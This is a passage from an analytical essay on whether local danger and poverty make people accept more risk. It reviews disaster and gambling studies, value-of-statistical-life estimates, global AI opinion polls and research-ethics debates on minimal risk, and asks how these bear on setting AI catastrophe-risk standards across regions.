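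In *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, Cameron and Shah (2015) had randomly selected people in rural Indonesia play gambling games for real money. People whose villages had suffered an earthquake in the previous three years were 10 percentage points less likely to choose the riskiest options, and after a flood they were 6 points less likely. These effects are large, because only about 17% of people would otherwise have chosen those options. The results held after the researchers accounted for how often each place had experienced floods or earthquakes over the previous 30 years.

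The victims had also come to expect more disasters. Cameron and Shah conclude that people who think they face more danger from nature take fewer risks in other parts of life. A later study that followed Indonesians over time, *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences in Indonesia*, found that victims remained more cautious for a decade. Earthquakes, which kill more people, affected them more than frequent but less deadly disasters.

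The 2011 earthquake in Japan seems to have had the opposite effect on men. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2018) used a national survey that asked the same people about a hypothetical lottery before and after the earthquake. Men who had experienced stronger shaking became more willing to take risks. The change was about as large five years later, and these men also gambled more. The researchers found no such pattern among women.

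Studies of war have also produced conflicting results. *Violent Conflict and Behavior* (Voors, Nillesen and colleagues, 2012) tested about 300 people in rural Burundi. Those exposed to more violence in the civil war took more risks, were more generous to their neighbours and were less willing to wait for a larger reward.

In *Violence and Risk Preference* (2014), Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues asked about a thousand people in Afghanistan to choose between a gamble and a sure sum, and also between two gambles. Standard theory says that both tasks should reveal the same attitude to risk, but people put an extra value on the sure sum. This preference for certainty was stronger among people who had lived near violence and had just been asked to recall a frightening experience. Because the effect depended on the combination, how people treat risk may depend on what they are thinking about that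 day as well as on what they have lived through.

This Afghan result is hard to apply to AI because no choice about AI offers certainty. Without advanced AI, people will still fall ill and die at times they can't predict. Someone who pays a lot to replace a gamble with a sure sum may not strongly prefer one uncertain future over another.

Disasters change people in different ways, and there are several possible reasons. A survivor who now expects more earthquakes has reason to be careful with his savings, as in Indonesia. But people who have just lost a great deal may gamble to get it back. *Variation in Risk Seeking Behaviour Following Large Losses* (Page, Savage and Torgler, 2014) reports an experiment in which homeowners were offered either $10 or a scratch card with a small chance of winning $500,000 after the 2011 floods in Brisbane. Owners whose homes had flooded were 50% more likely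 to take the card than similar owners whose homes had stayed dry.

A study's method may also affect its result. The Japanese researchers could compare each person's answers before and after the earthquake. The researchers in Burundi could only compare people after the war, so they had to argue that the violence had not mainly affected communities that were already more willing to take risks. Deaths and migration can also change who is left to take part in a study.

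Reviews have not found that exposure to danger consistently makes people either more or less willing to take risks. *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) describes conflicting results on how shocks affect preferences. *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) reports similarly mixed results for natural disasters and violent conflict, but more agreement that people become more cautious after economic crises.

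Even if these studies agreed, they would not show how constant danger affects people's willingness to take risks, because they measure the effect of a particular event. The Indonesian villagers may have become careful because the earthquake surprised them, whereas someone who has always lived with malaria and bad roads has had no sudden change in the danger she expects. People who grow up with danger may get used to it, or they may be cautious all their lives.

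### What people pay to avoid dying

Estimates of the value of a statistical life are more relevant here than money gambles, which are weak evidence of how people treat a risk to their lives. In theory, people in more danger could pay either more or less for safety, as an earlier section explained.

Alberini, Cropper and colleagues (2004) asked around 2,000 Americans and Canadians aged 40 to 75 what they would pay for a product that reduced their risk of dying. In *Does the Value of a Statistical Life Vary with Age and Health Status?* they report that people with heart disease, lung disease or cancer offered at least as much as healthy people, and perhaps more. Only people over 70 offered less, and the evidence for that was weak. The payments were hypothetical, but the results don't support the idea that sick people care less about a further risk to their lives.

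The differences between countries are far larger. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) put the average value of a statistical life at about $107,000 in low-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income ones. This sixty-fold gap does not necessarily mean that people in poor countries mind dying much less.

But the researchers calculated most of these values rather than measuring them. They started from an American value of $9.6 million and adjusted it for each country's income, using a rule they had derived from studies in a smaller set of countries. Under that rule, a country with 10% less income has a value of life roughly 10% lower. The gap in these values between rich and poor countries therefore follows from the gap in their incomes, and it isn't evidence that their people feel differently about death.

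People's incomes limit what they can pay to avoid danger. Suppose that two women would each give up 2% of a year's income to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. One earns $50,000 and would pay $1,000, so her value of a statistical life is $1 million. The other earns $1,000 and would pay $20, so hers is $20,000. Although both would give up the same share of their income, the second woman's sacrifice may well be harder, since her $20 would otherwise buy food. The fifty-fold difference in value comes entirely from their incomes.

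*Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life* (León and Miguel, 2017) compares travellers from rich and poor countries who faced the same choice. The airport that serves Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, is across a wide stretch of water from the city, and travellers could cross by ferry, helicopter, hovercraft or water taxi. The faster and safer options often cost more. From these choices, León and Miguel estimated an average value of a statistical life of $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the others. That gap is much smaller than the sixty-fold one, but people who fly are richer than most Africans, so this is further evidence that money matters a great deal. It is little evidence of how farmers who never fly think about risk.

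Estimates of what poor villagers would pay to prevent a death can be extremely low. In *Spring Cleaning* (2011), Kremer, Leino and colleagues observed how much further families in rural Kenya would walk to collect cleaner water from a protected spring, and converted the extra time into money. They calculated that it came to less than $1,000 for each child's death avoided. An hour of a poor villager's time is worth little in money, so even a long walk counts as a small payment. Parents may also have doubted that the cleaner water would protect their children. If so, the estimate reflects that doubt as well as what they would give up for a child's life.

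For AI, a more useful comparison would leave out money and measure how much risk of death people would accept for better health. A poor person has as many years of life to risk for a cure as a rich person of the same age and health, so a poor person's low willingness to pay for safety cannot show that they would accept a higher risk of death for better health.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is probably the technology most like advanced AI that a large international survey has covered. It means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying fine particles high in the atmosphere. A few countries could do it, and everyone would feel the effects. It might prevent deadly heat, but it could also change rainfall, and temperatures could rise quickly if the spraying stopped.

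For *Public Perceptions and Support of Climate Intervention Technologies across the Global North and Global South* (2024), Baum, Fritz and colleagues surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries about solar geoengineering and ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. People in the Global South, mostly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, saw more benefits in these technologies and supported them more strongly.

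Greater support for geoengineering could mean that people are more tolerant of risk, or that they are more afraid of climate change. Suppose that one farmer has a 40% chance of losing his farm to heat. Geoengineering would cut that to 10% but add a 15% chance that the rains fail, so his total risk would fall to about 25%. Another farmer, in a cooler country, has a 10% chance of losing his farm to heat. Geoengineering would halve that but add the same 15% chance of failed rains, so his total risk would double to about 20%. If both just want to keep their farms, the first will support geoengineering and the second will oppose it, even though they have the same attitude to risk.

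The survey fits this second explanation better. Baum and colleagues found that support for these technologies, especially solar geoengineering, was linked to being younger, thinking climate change urgent and feeling vulnerable to it. Age may partly reflect risk tolerance, since young people take more risks in most countries, but the other two factors concern the danger people already face. People in the Global South were also more worried that solar geoengineering would distribute risks unequally between rich and poor countries, and that these technologies would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They seem to have wanted help with a danger they recognized, but had serious doubts about how others would provide it.

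People who fear malaria or cancer may likewise support AI because they hope for a cure, and an outsider could mistake this for indifference to AI's dangers. But AI's medical benefits might not reach poor countries at all, whereas particles in the upper atmosphere would cool those countries, some more than others, whether or not anyone wanted to help them.

### From gambles to AI

People may behave quite differently when more is at stake than the €20 a student might lose in an experiment. In *Attitudes Toward Risk* (1980), the economist Hans Binswanger describes offering farmers in Indian villages real gambles, with prizes that rose from trivial sums to about a month's wages for a labourer. The farmers differed widely when the prizes were small. At the highest prizes, nearly all of them were moderately cautious, and wealth made no significant difference. If that pattern continues at higher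 stakes, the differences between countries in small gambles may shrink or disappear when people are deciding about their lives, though no experiment can test this directly.

Lottery players also know the odds and usually risk only their own money. Nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe from AI, and a person who accepted a chance of human extinction would also be risking the lives of her children and everyone she knows. Someone who takes big risks with her own savings may be very careful when other people share the risk.

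Disasters threaten lives and sometimes whole communities, but the people in these studies survived. They could compare what they feared with what happened, rebuild with help from elsewhere and prepare for the next earthquake. After human extinction, nobody would be left to do any of this. Disaster studies may still help predict how people would react to a regional harm, such as a cyberattack that closed the hospitals for a month. The Indonesian evidence suggests that survivors might turn against further risks from AI even if they had welcomed it before, while the Japanese evidence suggests that some men would become more willing to take them.

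Measured differences in risk tolerance are also small compared with other factors that affect whether AI is worth the risk. The student in the poorer country valued a 50% chance of €20 about 8% more than the American did. Reducing country B's chance of receiving a 20-year gain from 100% to 25% lowered its risk threshold by about two-thirds.

In a better study, researchers would describe the same AI system to people in several countries, with the same chance of catastrophe, the same number of extra years of life if things went well, and the same chance of receiving them. They would then ask how high the chance of catastrophe could rise before people would rather not have the system. People might still not believe the numbers, and some would be afraid to answer honestly. But if people in dangerous places accepted a higher chance of catastrophe than people of the same age elsewhere, that would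 be evidence of risk tolerance rather than of hope, fear or poverty.

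## What people in different regions say about AI

Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries what they think of AI. In most of these surveys, people in Asia and in poorer countries view AI more favourably than people in rich Western ones. This fits the idea that people who face more danger accept more risk, but there are other explanations. The size of the gap also depends heavily on whom the pollsters reached and what they asked.

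### The pattern and its exceptions

The market research company Ipsos asks people in its yearly AI Monitor survey whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2026, 85% agreed in China, 80% in India and 77% in Indonesia, but only 38% in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance* (2026). The 2025 round covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Overall, 59% saw more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said AI products made them nervous, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

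Other pollsters find a similar order of countries. In June 2026 the British firm Public First published a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Nigeria had the highest net share of people who thought AI would be good for society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*). The United States and Canada were the most pessimistic. Among Americans, 31% thought AI would make things better for society and 40% thought it would make them worse (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). Two years earlier, 39% had expected it to make things better and 34% worse.

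The communications firm SEC Newgate surveyed 20,473 people in 20 countries and territories in August and September 2026. Half of them saw the growing use of AI as positive for society. The share was highest in China, India and the United Arab Emirates, followed by Saudi Arabia and Brazil at 69% each, according to Arab News' *Saudis reveal AI optimism in new polling data* (2026).

Income explains some of this order. The Economics Observatory compared an earlier round of Ipsos results with income per person, adjusted for local prices, and found that people expected more benefits than drawbacks in every country below about $36,000. It also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, in which those in more developed countries were less hopeful about AI's effect on the economy. Singapore is an exception, since it is very rich but strongly optimistic. Language or culture may also matter,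 since the Economics Observatory finds that other English-speaking countries are nearly as sceptical as the United States.

The order changes when the question is about danger. In July and August 2025, the research firm GlobeScan asked people online in 33 markets how serious they considered various global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence". GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives the results for Generation Z, the youngest adults. The share who answered "very serious" was highest in India and the United States, at 40% each, and was 39% in Indonesia and South Africa. The table compares these answers with those to two other questions. The middle column comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation whose survey the next part describes.

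| | AI has more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2026) | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, 2025) | AI's dangers are "very serious" (GlobeScan, Generation Z, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | Not surveyed | 13% |
| India | 80% | 19% | 40% |
| Indonesia | 77% | 32% | 39% |
| Japan | About 50% | 28% | 12% |
| United States | 38% | 50% | 40% |

Many Indians and Indonesians seem both to expect AI to do more good than harm and to consider its dangers very serious. People in Japan are lukewarm about the benefits, but few young people there are alarmed. GlobeScan asked about AI as part of a list of global problems, so a country where people call most problems very serious would also score high on concern about AI. Even so, optimism about AI clearly doesn't mean that people see little danger in it.

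Two surveys from September 2026 also show how much people's answers about AI depend on the question. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. A Pew survey of 37 countries, published a few days earlier, found that people in 34 of them tended to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and increase inequality, according to Pew Research Center's *Social media and democracy around the world*. These results are compatible, since someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still expect AI to put people out of work.

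### Who answers the questions

Pew's 2025 survey is among the best evidence on poorer countries, because Pew interviewed people there face to face, while in rich countries it mostly used the phone. For *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), Pew questioned 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and surveyed Americans separately. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally both.

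The gap between rich and poorer countries is much smaller in this survey than in the Ipsos survey. Sixteen of the 25 countries are high-income and nine are middle-income. In the median high-income country, 36% of people were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 31% in the median middle-income country. The share who were mainly excited was about 16% in both groups. Germans and Kenyans were about equally likely to be mainly concerned, at 29% and 31%. South Koreans were the least likely, at 16%.

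People who had no opinion account for part of even this small gap. About 26% of Indians and 20% of Nigerians and Turks didn't choose any of the three answers, compared with 2% or less in most rich countries. Among people who did answer, the gap in concern falls from five points to under four. Only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned, and even fewer, 16%, were mainly excited.

Brazil ranked fourth for optimism about AI in Public First's survey and joint fourth in SEC Newgate's. In Pew's, it was among the most worried countries, with 48% mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited. Different question wording may explain some of this gap, but the surveys also reached different people.

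Online surveys miss people who are rarely online, and there are more such people in poor countries. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online. More than 80% of the employees who answered in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most Western countries. But Stanford HAI points out that AI use across whole populations is higher in richer countries. The Nigerians in the survey were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general.

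A 2026 survey of 1,864 young adults in ten African and South Asian countries is useful but has a similar problem, because its participants were probably already interested in AI. The charity Restless Development ran it with Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge, and the researchers describe it on the technology site Stuff. Two-thirds of the participants said they used AI every day, whereas Pew found in 2025 that at most a fifth of people under 35 in Kenya, Nigeria and India, three of the ten countries, had heard a lot about AI.

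Suppose 30% of a country's adults might join an online panel, and 80% of them favour AI, compared with 40% of all other adults. A poll of the panel would show 80% support when the true figure was 52%, an error of 28 percentage points.

Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies were still more positive about AI and more trusting of it after the researchers adjusted for age and education. This makes it less likely that sampling explains the whole gap. But a Nigerian graduate who fills in surveys on a laptop may think differently about AI from a graduate of the same age who shares a phone with her family, and the adjustment can't correct for that.

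### Answers under autocracy

Even a survey with a perfect sample can mislead if people are afraid to answer honestly. Four of the six emerging economies that the Melbourne study lists as especially positive about AI are autocracies: China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

SEC Newgate also asked people whether their country was heading in the right direction. In the Emirates 99% said yes, compared with an average of 49% across the survey, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE ranks 3rd globally for positive attitudes towards AI, says new report* (2026). The figure in Saudi Arabia was 97%. Many people in these two rich countries may be pleased with how things are going, but near-unanimity is rare where people can complain safely.

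Political scientists use list experiments to find out how much people hide. They randomly divide people into two groups, then give one group a list of, say, three harmless statements and the other the same list plus a sensitive one. People say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell whether a particular person agrees with the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

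Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick published list experiments from China in 2024. When asked directly, more than 90% of people said they supported the Communist Party. In the list experiments, estimated support was between 50% and 70%. People who count carelessly can make support look lower than it is, and the method may also miss people who are too frightened to be honest even about how many statements they agree with.

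People in autocracies do criticise AI, which is a safer subject than the Party. In the Emirates, 61% of people surveyed by SEC Newgate said AI increases risks to privacy, and 60% expected it to reduce job opportunities. In Saudi Arabia, 64% said it would help misinformation spread. But the Saudi government declared 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, and when a government makes a technology a national project, criticising the technology can sound like criticising the government.

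Fear of answering honestly is unlikely to explain the whole difference between China and the United States. To bring China's 85% down to the American 38%, more than half of the Chinese respondents who praised AI would have to be hiding their real opinion. The list experiments suggest that a smaller share falsely claim to support the Party itself. India's figure is almost as high as China's, even though India has elections and a noisy opposition. Fear probably matters more for questions about how the state uses AI, such as whether people mind facial recognition in the street. Honest answers to those questions would also reveal the most about how people in unfree countries value their liberties.

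### Why people might be optimistic

The Korea Times article, an opinion piece, offers an economic explanation. People welcome AI when it gives them expertise they lack and resist it when it replaces expertise they already have. An accountant at one of the four biggest firms earns $76,000 a year in New York and $3,000 in Cairo. If AI lets a firm move a New York job to Cairo and pay $10,000 for it, the American loses a career and the Egyptian more than triples her income. The two could then give a pollster opposite answers about AI even if they have the same attitude to risk.

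The young adults in the ten-country survey had similar hopes. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve education, and half expected it to improve their economic opportunities within five years. Between 32% and 50% in each country also worried about their future income. More than half in every African country surveyed except Nigeria said the cost of data limited their access, so they might not get the benefits they expected.

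In the United States, richer people are more favourable to AI than poorer people. In a 2025 Quinnipiac University poll cited by the Korea Times, 60% of people with household incomes above $200,000 thought AI would be mostly good for them day to day, compared with 26% of those with household incomes below $50,000. Poorer Americans also die younger, so the poll suggests that hardship itself does not make people favour AI. As with willingness to gamble, the pattern between countries runs the other way, with people in poorer countries more favourable to AI.

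People in poorer countries might also be optimistic because they have heard less about AI's risks. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI. Fewer than half of Indians and Kenyans had heard even a little. Within countries, though, people who knew more about AI were often more excited about it. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. The ten-country survey found that daily users worried more than others, especially about who owns their data and how powerful AI companies are. So familiarity seems to increase both excitement and some kinds of worry. Low awareness may better explain why so many Indians and Nigerians gave no answer than why others were hopeful.

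Concern about AI in different countries is more closely related to trust in government than to income. About 89% of Indians told Pew they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between this trust and the share of people mainly concerned about AI is about −0.5. The six countries with the least trust were Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy, Japan and the United States, and all except Japan were among the nine most concerned. Trust could also explain attitudes in Singapore, where 81% told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the highest figure in that survey.

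The same link appears among individuals. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the excited group had this trust, compared with 16% of the concerned group. The trust may cause the excitement, or people who are generally content may report both. If trust does come first, it works by making AI seem less dangerous, so people who expect their government to prevent accidents can want AI without being willing to tolerate much risk.

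Poor countries' younger populations explain only a little of their lower concern about AI. Older people were more concerned than younger people in most of the countries Pew surveyed. In Britain, 31% of people under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 35% of those aged 35 to 49 and 46% of those over 50. If 55% of British adults were under 35 and 20% were over 50, roughly as in Nigeria, British concern would be 35% instead of 39%, still far above Nigeria's 24%. The same change would lower concern in the United States by about one point, because young Americans are nearly as worried as old ones.

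American opinion of AI has also changed much faster than the dangers Americans face. The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, and it was 52% again in June 2026. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Americans' health and freedom did not change enough between 2022 and 2023 to explain the rise, so most of it was probably a reaction to AI itself and to news about it.

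### Danger and freedom at the same income

Poor countries tend to be more dangerous and less free than rich ones, so a link between poverty and optimism about AI could reflect danger or a lack of liberties. To separate these explanations, one has to compare countries with similar incomes. The study of 31 countries doesn't settle this, because level of development usually reflects health and schooling as well as income.

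Pew's results for 25 countries can be combined with World Bank figures for income and life expectancy and Freedom House's scores for political freedom to roughly test whether danger and freedom are related to concern about AI. The logarithm of income per person has a correlation of a little under 0.4 with the share of people who are mainly concerned. After accounting for income, the correlation with concern is about −0.1 for life expectancy and about 0.2 for freedom. If danger made people more relaxed about AI, the correlation for life expectancy should be clearly positive. People in freer countries may be slightly more worried than people in unfree countries with the same income. With only 25 countries, chance could easily produce either result.

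This test can't rule out an effect of danger, because life expectancy and income rise together so closely that few of the 25 countries are high on one and low on the other. Neither of two useful comparisons suggests that a more dangerous life makes people more relaxed about AI. South Africans live about five years less than Indonesians on average and have fairly similar incomes, but similar shares were mainly concerned (30% and 32%). Life expectancy is about 54 in Nigeria and 72 in India, and a slightly larger share of Nigerians than Indians were worried.

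There is even less evidence on freedom. The survey did not cover China, Saudi Arabia or the Emirates, and Turkey was the only country in it that Freedom House rates "not free". In Turkey, 26% were mainly concerned about AI, a smaller share than in Mexico or Argentina, but a fifth of Turks didn't choose any of the answers. A better test would use individual answers from many more countries and the death rate at each person's age.

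### Catastrophe, pace and acceptable risk

General questions about AI lump the possibility of disaster together with chatbots, jobs and medicine. Pollsters have asked about disaster separately, but mostly in rich countries. Ready Research's online catalogue, *AI Public Opinion Polling*, lists 13 questions on concern about extinction or catastrophe and 12 on superintelligence and loss of control, with each group covering ten countries. Another five questions, on how people perceive the risk of extinction, cover only two countries. Research on public opinion in general has the same bias towards rich countries. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review mainly of North American and European surveys, warns against generalising from them to other parts of the world.

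These are the questions that come closest to the subject of risk tolerance:

- In 2023 people in nine rich countries said whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea.
- Public First asked people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, what worried them about AI. Loss of human control was among the most common answers, and many people described AI "taking control". Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.
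- GlobeScan's question covered 33 markets but left people to decide for themselves what the dangers were. A student who fears unemployment and a student who fears extinction could both answer "very serious".
- Google and Ipsos asked people to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields and protecting industries through regulation. This is the closest to a question about pace. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries in September and October 2025. But the alternative to progress was protection for industries, so the answers can't show how people weigh a cure against a catastrophe.

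South Koreans do not fit neatly among either optimists or pessimists about AI. They agreed most that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, yet two years later they were the least concerned about AI in daily life. Perhaps they saw no conflict between using AI and wanting governments to guard against the worst outcomes. Agreeing may also have been easy because it required no sacrifice.

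Few comparisons between regions cover extreme risk, but there is one for AI researchers. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied in Asia rated the danger of extinction or a similar loss of control higher than those who had studied in North America or Europe, according to the Korea Times. Some of those who studied in Asia now live in the West, so the result can't be taken as the view of experts in Asia. But Asia also has many of the most optimistic publics, so the result is a reason not to assume that people in optimistic regions have dismissed the danger.

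None of these questions mentions how likely a catastrophe is, how much people would gain if AI went well, or whether they would receive the benefits. The Nigerians surveyed by Public First might accept a 5% chance of extinction in exchange for longer lives, or might refuse it as firmly as Canadians would. Even majority support would not settle whether anyone may impose the risk on those who disagreed.

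Most of the young people in the ten-country survey saw AI safety as a matter of governance more than technology, and they overwhelmingly wanted governments, rather than technology companies, to set the rules.

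## May local danger set the standard of acceptable risk?

Suppose a well-designed survey found that people in country B would accept a higher chance of catastrophe than people in country A for the same benefit. A company in A might then want to apply a looser safety standard to harms that fall mainly on B. Medical researchers have faced nearly the same question for more than forty years in deciding how much risk a study may bring to people who already face high risk.

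### Whose daily life?

American researchers who want to study people usually need approval from a review board, which asks whether the study involves more than "minimal risk". If it doesn't, the study gets a lighter review, and the board can sometimes waive informed consent. The same threshold helps limit what researchers may do to children in studies that offer them no medical benefit. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a risk is minimal if its probability and magnitude are "not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine medical and psychological tests.

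The definition doesn't specify whose daily life counts. On the relative reading, the standard is the daily life of the people in the study, so researchers may expose people in a dangerous place to more risk. On the uniform reading, the standard is the daily life of an average healthy person in a safe place, so the limit is the same everywhere.

Road deaths show how much the two readings differ. The World Health Organization estimated 27.5 road deaths per 100,000 people in low-income countries in 2016, and 8.3 in high-income ones. If the risk of a day's travel set the limit, the relative reading would allow a study in a low-income country to be more than three times as dangerous as one in a high-income country. The permitted risk would also fall when the government repaired the roads and rise when a war broke out.

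American officials have been inconsistent about whose daily life sets the limit for minimal risk. In 1977 a national commission proposed a definition that referred to healthy children. Officials then dropped the word "healthy" because they feared it would block valuable research, according to Różyńska (2025), in *How best to interpret the minimal risk threshold in the EU Regulation*. In 1981 the health department explained that the definition referred to the daily lives of the people in the study. But the Code of Federal Regulations has separate rules for research on prisoners, and these refer to healthy people, so the dangers of prison don't raise the limit.

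The philosopher Loretta Kopelman made the best-known case against the relative reading. She argued that it lets researchers expose children in a heavily polluted district to more risk than children in a clean one because they are already worse off, so they bear more of the burdens of research. Most American advisory bodies came to agree with her. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical and Policy Issues in Research Involving Human Participants* (2001) rejects the relative reading as unjust because it would give sick people weaker protection than healthy ones. The commission preferred a standard based on risks familiar to the general population, such as driving to work or having a blood test.

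In *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, the bioethicist David Wendler notes that a standard based on daily life would seem to allow enormous risks for children in war zones. South Africa's Medical Research Council avoids this problem by basing its standard on the daily lives of "people in a stable society".

Advisers to HHS, the US health department, considered a case similar to the AI question. American researchers want to hold group discussions about relief aid in South Asian villages devastated by a tsunami and violent unrest. Hunger, illness and violence are part of daily life there, but the advisers concluded that this "does not alter the minimal risk threshold". They also judged the discussions riskier there than they might be in a safer place, because a villager could suffer if the local authorities learned of her complaints.

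AI developers could apply the same method to regional harms. In an earlier example, criminals using one hacking tool had a 0.1% yearly chance of shutting down one country's hospitals and a 2.5% chance of shutting down another's. If the limit were 0.5% everywhere, the tool would pass in the first country and fail in the second. A developer that tested it only against well-defended hospitals would miss the failure.

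The advisers also considered people who are used to a particular harm. A bone marrow biopsy isn't a minimal risk for leukaemia patients just because they may have had several, since another one hurts as much and carries the same risk of infection. But an interview about dying may distress a patient less if she has already discussed death in a support group. Familiarity therefore matters only when it reduces the harm. Someone who has lived with malaria all her life may be used to danger, but that wouldn't reduce what she would lose in an AI catastrophe.

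### Why people put up with daily risks

The uniform reading still uses daily life as its measure, and some ethicists doubt that it should. David Resnik proposed dropping daily life from the definition and comparing research only with routine examinations. For healthy adult volunteers, he suggested a fixed ceiling of a 1% chance of serious harm. A fixed ceiling treats every region alike, but the number has to be justified. Resnik based his on the risks of medical procedures, jobs and other activities, and *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* finds his derivation opaque.

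Wendler objects that people ignore many everyday risks because they misjudge them or can't practically avoid them, which doesn't justify exposing a child to equal risks. He would instead compare research with charitable activities that society accepts for children, such as collecting donations or planting crops, because in both the child takes a small risk to help others.

In *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, Binik (2017) replies that people have good reasons to accept most daily risks, even if they misjudge how large those risks are. Parents who learned the true danger of driving to the shop would probably still drive, because driving lets them live the kind of life they want. Binik applies this argument only to children whose lives are going well. A child in a war zone gets nothing in return for the danger of shelling. Much of the background risk in country B, such as malaria, also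 brings people there nothing they want. The risks they have to endure are therefore poor evidence of the risks they would accept.

The best argument for the relative reading is that a child in a clinic can't also be on a dangerous street. If the clinic is no more dangerous than the street, the study doesn't increase her total risk. Binik accepts this for harms that end with the procedure, but points out that a drug may still be affecting the child when she cycles home. The argument fails for AI for a similar reason. AI development doesn't keep people in B away from malaria or bad roads, so the risk of an AI catastrophe would add to the risks they already face.

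### When danger does justify more risk

A woman with leukaemia can reasonably take a drug that would be too dangerous for a healthy woman, because it may cure her. Her illness doesn't justify an extra biopsy that only helps the researchers. Różyńska makes a similar point against European rules that compare the risks of some research with those of a patient's usual treatment. Patients accept the dangers of treatment because they expect to benefit from it, and this kind of research doesn't offer them that benefit.

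Local danger can be a good reason to accept a risky remedy for that danger, but not an unrelated risk. Bostrom's surgery analogy concerns a risky remedy, so it supports accepting a larger AI risk for people in B only to the extent that AI would treat what is killing them.

Companies may find it easy to blur this difference, because the same firm can work on a malaria vaccine and on a system that might escape control. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission addressed a similar problem in medicine, where researchers could add a risky test to a study of a promising drug and use the drug's benefits to defend the whole study. It recommended that review boards assess each part of a study separately, so that the benefits of one part don't justify the risks of another. By this rule, a company couldn't cite its malaria research to defend releasing an agent without the usual safeguards, unless the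 research needed that release. The parts of AI development are harder to separate than the drug and the test, since the abilities that help a system design vaccines may also help it do harm. But many decisions about testing and release have nothing to do with medicine.

### The World Bank memo

The idea that harm matters less in poor countries has rarely had a blunter statement than a World Bank memo of 12 December 1991. In it Summers (1991), in *The Lawrence Summers Memo*, then the Bank's chief economist, asked whether the Bank should encourage polluting industries to move to poorer countries. Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001) reports that the passage came from comments on a draft report by another economist, Lant Pritchett, who said he had meant it as an "ironic aside". Summers took responsibility because he had signed it. Whatever the two men intended, the reasoning is worth examining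 because cost-benefit analysts can reach similar conclusions in earnest. It has three premises:

- The cost of illness and early death depends on the earnings people lose, so the same pollution costs least where wages are lowest.
- The first units of pollution do less damage than later ones, so moving some of it from a dirty city to a place with clean air reduces the total damage.
- People care more about a clean environment as they become richer and live longer. The memo's example is a substance that slightly raises the chance of prostate cancer, which will worry people less in a country where many children die before the age of five.

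These premises support a policy only if one also assumes that the Bank should encourage whatever produces the largest total gain, regardless of who gets it.

The first premise is that a life's value depends on income. Economists now usually use the value of a statistical life instead of lost earnings, but the result is similar. At the averages given earlier, a factory that kills ten people a year does $64 million of damage annually in a high-income country and about $1 million in a low-income one. Moving it to the low-income country would count as a large gain even if it then killed 50 people a year. The Economist, which published the memo, objected to treating a rich man's life as worth more than a poor man's but accepted the basic case for moving pollution, according to Korten (1992).

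These values have a legitimate use in budgeting. If a poor country's health ministry spent $6.4 million to prevent each death, it would run out of money after preventing very few. A lower figure helps it spend a small budget where it will save the most people. But the figure measures what people can afford to spend on their own safety, not how much a stranger harms them by killing them. An AI company that used it to compare regional harms would count about sixty deaths in the poorest countries as equal to one in the richest.

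The second premise is true of only some pollutants. Each additional unit of lead, for example, seems to damage a child's intelligence more at low levels of exposure than at high ones. A poor country may also have fewer doctors to notice and treat the harm.

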